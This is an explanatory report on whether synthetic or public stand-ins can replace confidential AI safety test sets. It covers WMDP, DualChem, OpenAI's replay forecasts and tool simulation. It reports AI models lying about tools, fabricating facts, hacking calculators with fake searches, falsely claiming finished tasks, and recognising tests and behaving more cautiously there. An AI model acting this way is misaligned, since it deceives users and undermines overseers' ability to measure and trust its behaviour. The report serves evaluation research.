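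A synthetic test set can be more accurate for a small group than the real test set it was generated from. The generative model has no information beyond the real test set, but it can use data from the other groups. If income depends on education in much the same way for everyone, the model can learn that pattern from the whole dataset and apply it to a group with only 20 members. This introduces some bias, because the group may differ from the rest, but it removes a lot of random error.

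The same trade-off could arise in a safety test. Suppose a confidential set has only 20 prompts about a rare hazard, and a model's true violation rate on such prompts is 10%. The standard error of the measured rate is then 6.7 percentage points. If 1,000 synthetic prompts are slightly too easy and give an expected rate of 7%, their typical error is about 3.1 points, less than half of that. But with 12,000 real prompts and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.13 points, and a synthetic set with even half a point of bias would be less accurate.

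The case for synthetic data holds when the real sample is small, the generator's bias is smaller than the sample's random error, and the rare group resembles the rest of the data. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real records or already plenty. They tested it only on tables, where columns such as age and ethnicity define the groups. Safety prompts have no such columns, and prompts about a rare hazard may be dangerous because they don't resemble the others.

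The approach also needs access to the confidential records, because the generative model learns from them. It can help an evaluator with a small confidential set get more out of it, but it gives no reason to expect a public synthetic set to outperform a large confidential one.

### Which faults more items can cure

A larger test has less random error, but most of the reasons AI-written and human-written tests disagree are systematic. When Yuan and colleagues simply combined several models' tests, the models that wrote them still had an average advantage of 0.021. This advantage barely changed when they increased the number of items per subject from 50 to 200.

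As the false-pass example showed, adding items doesn't correct for a test that is too easy. Gill and colleagues suspect that their step-by-step instructions made the questions more valid but also easier, while human writers interpreted the rules more loosely and wrote more varied problems. A stronger generator may help. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which compares tests for conversational agents written by five AI models, finds that more capable models tend to write better and more complex tests. GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, so current generators might produce a smaller gap than the one in the DROP scores. But a more complex test isn't necessarily as hard as the confidential set it has to replace.

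Instructions for generating safety tests can deliberately make the prompts easier. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates prompts from existing collections of harmful requests and from reports of real AI incidents. For one category, it tells the generator to use direct requests of one to three sentences, without role play or hypothetical framing. This is a sensible way to test whether a model refuses plain requests. But if the difficult prompts in a confidential set rely on disguise, a stand-in built this way would miss the failures they cause.

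Generating more items can partly make up for a lack of variety if the evaluator keeps only the least similar ones. Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled one another even on different topics. In the two languages they examined most closely, 22% of Gemini's texts were heavily repetitive. Generating more text in the same way mostly adds similar text. But when they generated 200 texts and kept the 50 least similar, all three models' advantage on their own texts shrank, and Claude's disappeared.

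Making a test larger doesn't fix wrong answer keys, because the proportion of them stays the same. Wrong keys favour the model that wrote the test, since it often makes the same mistake when it answers, while a rival that answers correctly loses the mark. Yuan and colleagues had each generator reconsider its keys after seeing other models' answers, which raised the share of correct keys from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than one in ten were still wrong. In a safety test, the equivalent is a harmless prompt labelled as one the model should refuse. Human review can correct such errors, but it won't make the test as hard as one written by people. In the CondaQA and DROP experiment, people supplied the answers to the AI-written questions, and those versions were still easier.

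A generator can also share blind spots with the model under test. A generator that doesn't recognise a kind of manipulation as harmful is unlikely to write prompts about it, and a closely related model may be just as likely to fall for it. AI-written tests can also contain shortcuts, which are clues that let a model guess the answer without doing the task. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) examined AI-written examples for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each example shared more words than in human-written examples, and shared words were a stronger clue to the answer. That study was about training data, but a test with the same flaw would give higher scores to models that rely on the clue.

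Using several generators works better here than adding items. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of generators from three to seven and kept the test the same size, the average advantage fell from 0.031 to 0.008. Their full method also corrects answer keys, rewords questions and gives less weight to the more biased tests. It raised the average correlation with human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Using several generators can't fill a gap that they all share, though, and shared gaps are quite possible when companies train their models on similar text.

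Extra items can help most with rare cases, if the evaluator knows how common those cases should be. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), model-written text contains fewer unusual or extreme examples than human text. In the earlier example, disguised prompts made up 5% of the confidential set, and the model failed on all of them and no others. If a generator writes such prompts only 0.5% of the time, the measured failure rate will be about 0.5% whether the synthetic set has 400 prompts or 4,000.

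The larger set does contain about 20 disguised prompts instead of two, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often the model fails them. The evaluator can then correct the overall failure rate by giving those prompts a total weight of 5%, their share in the confidential set. Someone with access to the confidential prompts must first count the disguised ones, and the method can't work for a kind of prompt that the generator never writes.

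## Can a test without dangerous content replace one that contains it?

A test without dangerous content can help show that a weak model is safe, but nobody has shown that it can replace one that contains it for a strong model. Questions about making weapons can be too hazardous to publish, so public tests ask about safer knowledge that someone making a weapon would probably also need. A model that lacks this knowledge may be unable to help someone make a weapon, but most capable models now have it, and they may or may not be able to help.

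The AI-written tests in the previous section were meant to resemble the originals as closely as possible. A safer test has to differ from the confidential one in the most important respect, because it must leave out the dangerous knowledge. Its validity therefore depends on how the knowledge it does test is connected to the dangerous knowledge.

### How WMDP avoids dangerous questions

The best-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because AI companies were testing for hazardous knowledge in private, which made it hard for other researchers to work on reducing that knowledge in models. The first version had 4,157 questions with four options each and cost over $200,000 to develop.

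Specialists first worked out how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack. They then wrote questions about three kinds of safer knowledge:

- precursors, such as earlier research that a more dangerous project would build on
- neighbours, which are close to a sensitive topic but on the safe side of the boundary
- components, such as one of the several parts that make up a cyberweapon

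At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Li and colleagues removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two additional specialists reviewed every question for sensitive content. Lawyers then helped check the whole set against US export controls. Each removal made the public test safer but less representative of the knowledge it stands in for.

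Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. They suggest that a high score could prompt fuller testing, for instance by biosecurity experts, and warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

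### The check against 122 withheld questions

Reviewers had removed 122 biology questions from the public WMDP benchmark as too sensitive, and Li and colleagues used these as a private test. They ran two models on both sets, before and after "unlearning", a training procedure meant to erase a subject from a model. Unlearning cut one model's public biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Both models had similar accuracy on the public and private questions at each stage, so the researchers concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

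This is the right kind of check, but it is weak evidence. It covers only two models, and with 122 questions the margin of error on a score of 65% is about 8 percentage points. The unlearning was also very broad, cutting the first model's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 22.9%. Its score on the private questions would therefore probably have fallen even if those questions had little specific connection with the public ones.

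The private questions were also unusually similar to the public ones. They came from the same project and had the same format, and the writers had intended to publish them until a reviewer objected. The check therefore supports using a model's knowledge of safer facts to estimate its knowledge of somewhat more dangerous ones. It doesn't test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task.

### Shortcuts and high scores

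O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the subject, by always choosing the longest answer. A model that knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well. They therefore also used a smaller set of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. This removed almost a third of the 1,273 questions in the current biology section.

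In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI criticises WMDP for covering hazardous subjects in a textbook-like way. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, much more informative because it asks about practical laboratory skills that people seldom write down.

WMDP also has little room left to measure progress. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in the original paper. OpenAI's later o1 model scored about 87% on the benchmark, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world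 risk. A public test of easier knowledge could therefore show almost no change while the risk rises.

Developers still use WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes results on WMDP's chemistry questions. It describes these questions as a measure of relevant knowledge and states that they don't test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

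### DualChem

A newer chemistry benchmark, DualChem, tests some of what WMDP leaves out. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents it as the first benchmark from a research agreement between Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Government experts advised on its scope and categories.

DualChem consists of 600 questions that chemistry experts wrote about realistic laboratory work. The same answer could help a student with an experiment or someone planning harm. The benchmark measures whether models answer correctly, whether they recognise the possible misuse, and whether they refuse.

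Scale AI tested more than 30 models on DualChem. They averaged about 50% accuracy and the best scored about 67%, so the benchmark can still distinguish between strong models. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, and their judgments of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with experts' judgments. A test of knowledge alone would miss both problems.

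People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. This comparison is more direct evidence of risk than a model's own score because it measures how much the model helps someone. But the participants were still answering questions, and those with AI did no better than the average model alone.

The DualChem announcement gives overall results and the areas of chemistry covered, but doesn't specify which questions are public or whether the government asked Scale AI to withhold any. It also reports no comparison with a test that contains more dangerous content. DualChem may be a better test than WMDP, but these results don't establish how well it predicts a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon.

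### What a low score can rule out

A low score on the safer test rules out a dangerous ability only under two assumptions, either of which can be wrong: that the dangerous task requires the knowledge tested, and that the score shows the model lacks it.

A model can score badly on questions it is able to answer. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) tested SciGuard, a safety system for chemistry AI, on WMDP. The instructions told the model to choose an answer at random if a question might involve hazardous information. Accuracy fell, which the researchers interpreted as stronger resistance to misuse. The system may resist misuse better while the instruction is in place, but the instruction doesn't remove any chemistry knowledge from the underlying model.

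Unlearning changes the model itself, but its effects may not last. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored an unlearned model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

Leaving the knowledge out from the start gives a more reliable result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their models' training data. The models scored poorly on WMDP's biology questions and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, so their low scores are good evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

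But the filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. A model with web access may therefore not need to remember the facts that WMDP tests. The researchers argue that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little. This is persuasive if the person only needs to find a fact, but less so if they also need help to understand or apply it.

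A low WMDP score is most informative about a model that has no access to outside sources, that users can't retrain, and that answers as well as it can. Few leading models now score low enough for this to be useful.

### What a high score leaves open

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a rare comparison of public and private tests. Meta ran its Code World Model and three other downloadable models on WMDP, which is public, and on several private biology tests. It published the scores on the private tests but not the tests themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions and on three of the private tests.

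| Model | WMDP biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 69.5 |

The models rank in almost the same order on WMDP as on the private tests, with the same model last. But Llama and gpt-oss-120b scored the same on WMDP, while gpt-oss-120b did better on all three private tests. Two of those gaps could be due to chance, but the largest, 13 points on the virology test, probably isn't, and someone who saw only the WMDP scores would have missed it.

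Some private tests are less dangerous than others. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, experts identified laboratory work relevant to a biological attack and wrote questions about organisms and toxins with similar properties but less potential for harm. Meta still keeps these questions private, so using less harmful organisms and toxins may not be enough to make a test publishable.

The cybersecurity results show more clearly that knowledge and ability can differ. Llama had the highest score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, at 70.5%, and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, at 61.4%. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, Llama solved the fewest (7) and gpt-oss-120b the most (11), though a difference that small could be chance. In another test, Llama completed more of the intermediate steps needed to break into ten practice computers, which is consistent with its WMDP score. But none of the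 four models fully broke into any of the computers, even with hints.

High scores on biology tests can still be a warning sign. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who used AI models with novices who had only the internet. The AI users were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks, which suggests that beginners can make use of the models' knowledge. But the participants did all the tasks on a computer, so the study can't show whether they would have succeeded in a laboratory.

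### How to check a safer test

Staff with security clearance could run the same models on the safer and the dangerous tests in a secure environment to measure directly how well the results agree. They would publish only the agreement statistics, as *GIM* did for the public and private parts of a harmless test.

The most useful statistic would be the share of models scoring low on the safer test that still exceed the danger limit on the private one. To estimate it, evaluators would need to include many low-scoring models. If attackers could give the models web access or train them further, evaluators would also need to test them under those conditions.

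These statistics would reveal very little about the questions. A detailed breakdown by topic could be riskier, since it might show an attacker which models are best at which parts of a dangerous task.

Li and colleagues' test of two models on 122 withheld questions is the closest published example of such a check. Meta tested four models on a wider range of skills, but four is far too few to estimate how often a safer test would miss a dangerous model. SecureBio publishes OpenAI models' scores on private tests that range from general biology to more dangerous topics. If such scores are published regularly, they could eventually cover enough models for a proper comparison.

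When even a private test would be too dangerous, researchers have to rely on tasks they can safely run. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how similar tasks are to one another and checking whether results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks. They would extend the prediction to a dangerous task only if it passed this check, and they suggest requiring it to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on new data (*R*² above 0.25).

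An *R*² of 0.25 is a low bar for a safety decision. It leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained and reduces the typical prediction error by only about 13% compared with predicting the average every time. Whether results on the safe tasks predict results on the dangerous one would also remain untested, and the dangerous task may require skills that none of the safe ones do.

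## Can public conversations predict how a model behaves with real users?

Public conversations can predict roughly how often a chatbot will misbehave in ordinary use, but are much less reliable when it uses tools. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which forecast its models' behaviour from private ChatGPT conversations and from the public WildChat collection, then compared both forecasts with what the models did after release. Weapons tests can't be checked this way without allowing the harm they are meant to predict.

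The study shows how to test a stand-in for private data, and how accurate a good one can be. It doesn't show that synthetic conversations would work, because WildChat consists of real conversations from 2023 and 2024.

### How OpenAI made its forecasts

Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with a new model, in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
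2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, do the same count on real conversations with the new model.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered prohibited content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Eight covered misconduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last covered any statement in the model's written reasoning that it was being tested.

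GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply using the same instructions before and after release. If it was slightly too strict, the predicted and observed rates would both be too high, and the comparison would still be fair. But if it couldn't detect a particular kind of deception, both rates would omit it, and the forecast would look accurate anyway.

The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's programming tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so "real use" here means ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

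Most of these rates are tiny, so OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures errors as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. If the observed rate is 20 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error factor of 2. The paper reports a median error factor of 1.5.

### How accurate the forecasts were

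The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The forecasts came from replaying conversations with GPT-5.2, the model before it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
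| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using search as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly showed that lying about tools would triple, but five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two. None was too high by more than a factor of 1.5. A developer who used these forecasts to decide on a release would therefore be more likely to get a false pass than a false alarm.

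Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a conventional test made from user messages that had caused failures before.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

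The results did not support the first hypothesis. To compare forecasts, the researchers used the average negative log-likelihood, a score that is lower for better forecasts. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability *p* and it occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the score is:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

The penalty is heaviest when the forecast says a behaviour will be rare and it turns out to be common. The replay method scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a one-sided test). A few common behaviours determined this result. The replay method would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a much worse one if lying about tools were excluded.

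Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories.

The second hypothesis did better. Scores on the challenging prompts can't serve directly as forecasts, because users seldom send such messages. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence but produced violent content in only 13.7 of every 100,000 real replies. For each category, the researchers therefore used three earlier models to fit a line between the logarithm of the test's failure rate *x* and the logarithm of the real rate *q*:

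log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Replay was more accurate than these converted scores in 6 of 9 categories and on average (*p* = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this as confirmation. They had also improved the replay software after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts, which they registered before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

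Replay had a clearer advantage in predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of some type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so the scores showed no change, while the real rate rose or fell by factors of 2.5 to 18.

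The search for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, as the third hypothesis predicted. This result depends on the search being able to detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that it can is a retrospective search that found calculator hacking (the fake searches in the last row of the table), which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the search may be less sensitive to subtler misbehaviour.

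### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was the least accurate. An error like this has two possible sources. The openings of the old conversations may differ from those the new model will receive, or the replay's software and tools may differ from the live product's.

To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations. Because this replay used the right openings, any remaining gap from the observed rate had to come from the environment. They could then measure the effect of the openings alone by comparing this replay with the original one.

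The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect these errors arose because they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. They also found that the two kinds of error sometimes cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate despite both.

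A public stand-in supplies only the opening prompts of conversations. Even an exact copy of the confidential prompts could give the wrong failure rate if outsiders run the model with different tools or settings than its users do.

The conversation openings still matter, partly because they go out of date quickly. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the product during those periods explain some of this, but the researchers think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

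People may also give a more capable model tasks that they never gave the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Conversations with earlier models would contain few such tasks to replay.

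### Harms too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in every ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 30 million. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily.

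Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for their higher share of the sample. This requires knowing which conversations those are, and it can't reveal a failure that only a new tool or ability makes possible. For the most severe harms, they still recommend tests that try to provoke those harms, which evaluators often keep confidential.

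### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues sampled 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The loss in accuracy from using public data is the difference between the two, which is modest. But a factor of 2.44 is still a large error near a threshold. If the forecast failure rate is 1%, an error of that size would put the true rate at about 0.4% or 2.4%, so the forecast can't show whether a model meets a 1.5% limit.

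Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more useful for telling common failures from rare ones. In a companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000.

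The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misconduct that are most relevant to tasks with tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations don't involve tasks with tools. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

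WildChat is an unusual sample of chatbot use even without the tools. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger edition of it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat had too many heavy users and many automated requests built from templates. By the end of the period they studied, 55% of WildChat conversations asked the model to write text, compared with 12% on Copilot. An evaluator using a general similarity score, such as one based on a classifier, might well have rejected WildChat. Forecasts based on it were still useful, which suggests that many ordinary failures don't depend much on what makes it unusual.

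Another obstacle is that developers usually don't show outside evaluators a model's full written reasoning. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error factor for misconduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident reply may not reveal uncertainty in the model's reasoning.

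Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a synthetic method from Anthropic in which an AI model plays the user and simulates tools in scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The researchers had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and their rankings under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

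This agreement is striking for two such different methods, but it is weak evidence that either can replace the other. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgment about when to refuse, may drive both scores. The rankings could then agree even if neither method measured serious misbehaviour well. The judge's grades may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Regrading with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The researchers also had no data on how often other companies' models misbehave with real users, so they couldn't check whether the shared ranking was right.

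### How easily models recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. This ability is part of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

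Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or test and asked which it was. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's work.

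| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The replayed conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, and their rates on the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real conversations.

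The model detected conventional tests almost perfectly, mostly by relying on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". These tests included a mathematics competition and a set of programming tasks. People wrote the mathematics questions, so a test doesn't have to be synthetic to be recognisable. The study didn't include synthetic imitations of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which might be much harder to detect.

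Newer models may recognise tests that older ones did not. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% at a late stage. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than its earlier models did. The next model could therefore easily recognise a stand-in as a test, even if the reference models took it for real use.

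### Does recognition change behaviour?

Models often behave more cautiously when they recognise a test, but it is hard to show that the recognition causes the caution. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 55 harmful requests 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning identified the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning identified the request as a test of its safety.

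Part of this gap comes from the requests themselves, since a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and lead to a refusal. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap between no awareness and safety awareness from 45 percentage points to 35.

Zhuang and Aranguri then tested for a causal effect by inserting a sentence about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. The choice of sentence changed the model's compliance rate by 22 points in their main comparison. But the paper contradicts itself on whether the sentences about safety made the model more or less compliant, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

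Feng and colleagues tried the reverse, suppressing test awareness inside the model. They identified the 5,000 neurons (units in the network) whose activity changed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level for the rest of the reasoning. Before this change, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, 1.4% or less did.

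One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even where it would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. So when a model becomes less cautious after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, they may have weakened its tendency to refuse rather than shown how it behaves when it believes a situation is real.

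A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. Yet in every model, they found an internal signal that partly separated test prompts from real conversations. The signal's strength was barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test (correlations below 0.19).

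A stand-in's validity depends partly on whether models recognise it as a test more easily than the confidential set. If models recognise both and behave better on both, the two scores will agree closely, but both will understate the failure rate. Comparing the sets can't reveal this, so evaluators also need some evidence from real use. If models recognise only the stand-in, only its score will understate the failure rate, which could produce false passes.

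### Can simulated tools pass for real ones?

An AI agent may run commands, edit files and search the web hundreds of times during one task. Evaluators can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so another model has to simulate each tool's output.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session and two endings, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time at first. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

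- the record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- read-only access to online services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions this way, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones. This second check matters more because a simulation can convince a judge and still change what the agent does.

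The result shows that invented tool responses can be realistic, but the simulator had an unusual amount of private material. A public benchmark could include a copy of some public code, but not confidential sessions or a company's internal services. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge. The simulator and judge both used GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect flaws that this one missed.

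A simulator can work with less help when the task is ordinary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that the UK AI Security Institute built to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers summarised real programming sessions by the institute's staff and had a model simulate the user and the tools from those summaries. They then asked models to tell the real and simulated sessions apart. The best was right 62% of the time, and most did no better than guessing.

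The models still rated the sessions that mattered most for safety as more test-like than real use, even though the simulated tools were of the same quality. In these sessions, the researchers gave an AI research assistant opportunities to sabotage safety work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. More convincing tools won't help if the task itself reveals that the session is a test. However, Souly and colleagues note that if real users set the same suspicious tasks, a model would suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the simulation would still be representative.

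## What can leak from a confidential set through its synthetic version?

A synthetic version of a confidential test set can reveal facts about people, the test items themselves or dangerous knowledge, even if it repeats no item word for word. Each kind of leak needs its own check, because a synthetic set can hide everyone's identity and still reveal what the test contains. Differential privacy, the strongest formal protection, limits what anyone can learn about a single record. It isn't designed to hide knowledge that many records share, and current methods of applying it also remove much of the detail the synthetic set needs to replace the original.

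### One item, three losses

Suppose a confidential set contains a real message from a farmer who names his village and asks how to turn a pesticide into a nerve agent, along with an expert's correct answer that evaluators use for grading. If an AI model rewrites the message without the village, this may protect the farmer's identity, but a developer who trains on the rewrite has in effect trained on the test item. If the model instead invents a request about a different poison, the original item stays secret, but the answer to the new request could still teach someone to make a weapon.

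To protect the people in the source data, an evaluator has to check whether the synthetic set reveals more about them than about similar people who aren't in that data. To protect the test items, the evaluator has to check whether training on the synthetic set raises a model's score on the confidential one. For dangerous knowledge, the evaluator has to check how much a reader can learn from the synthetic set, whether or not that knowledge came from the confidential set.

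### How agencies measure disclosure risk

Statistical agencies traditionally worry about identity disclosure, in which someone works out which record belongs to a known person, and attribute disclosure, in which someone learns a new fact about that person. A fully synthetic file contains no real person's record, so attribute disclosure is usually the greater concern. To measure it, staff imagine an intruder who knows a few facts about someone, such as age, occupation and district. They check whether the synthetic records matching those facts all share another detail, such as an illness, and count how often the real person has it too.

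A correct guess doesn't prove that anything leaked. If most retired miners in a district have lung disease, the intruder would often guess right about a miner who never took part in the survey. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about exact matches between real and synthetic records. Two people can have the same values by coincidence, so a match doesn't prove that the generator memorised anyone. A file with no exact matches may still leak private information.

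A control group can separate leaks from coincidental matches. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) split the source records at random into two halves and generate synthetic data from only one. They search the synthetic data for rare details from both halves. Matches with the unused half, which they call phantom disclosures, show how many matches to expect without a leak.

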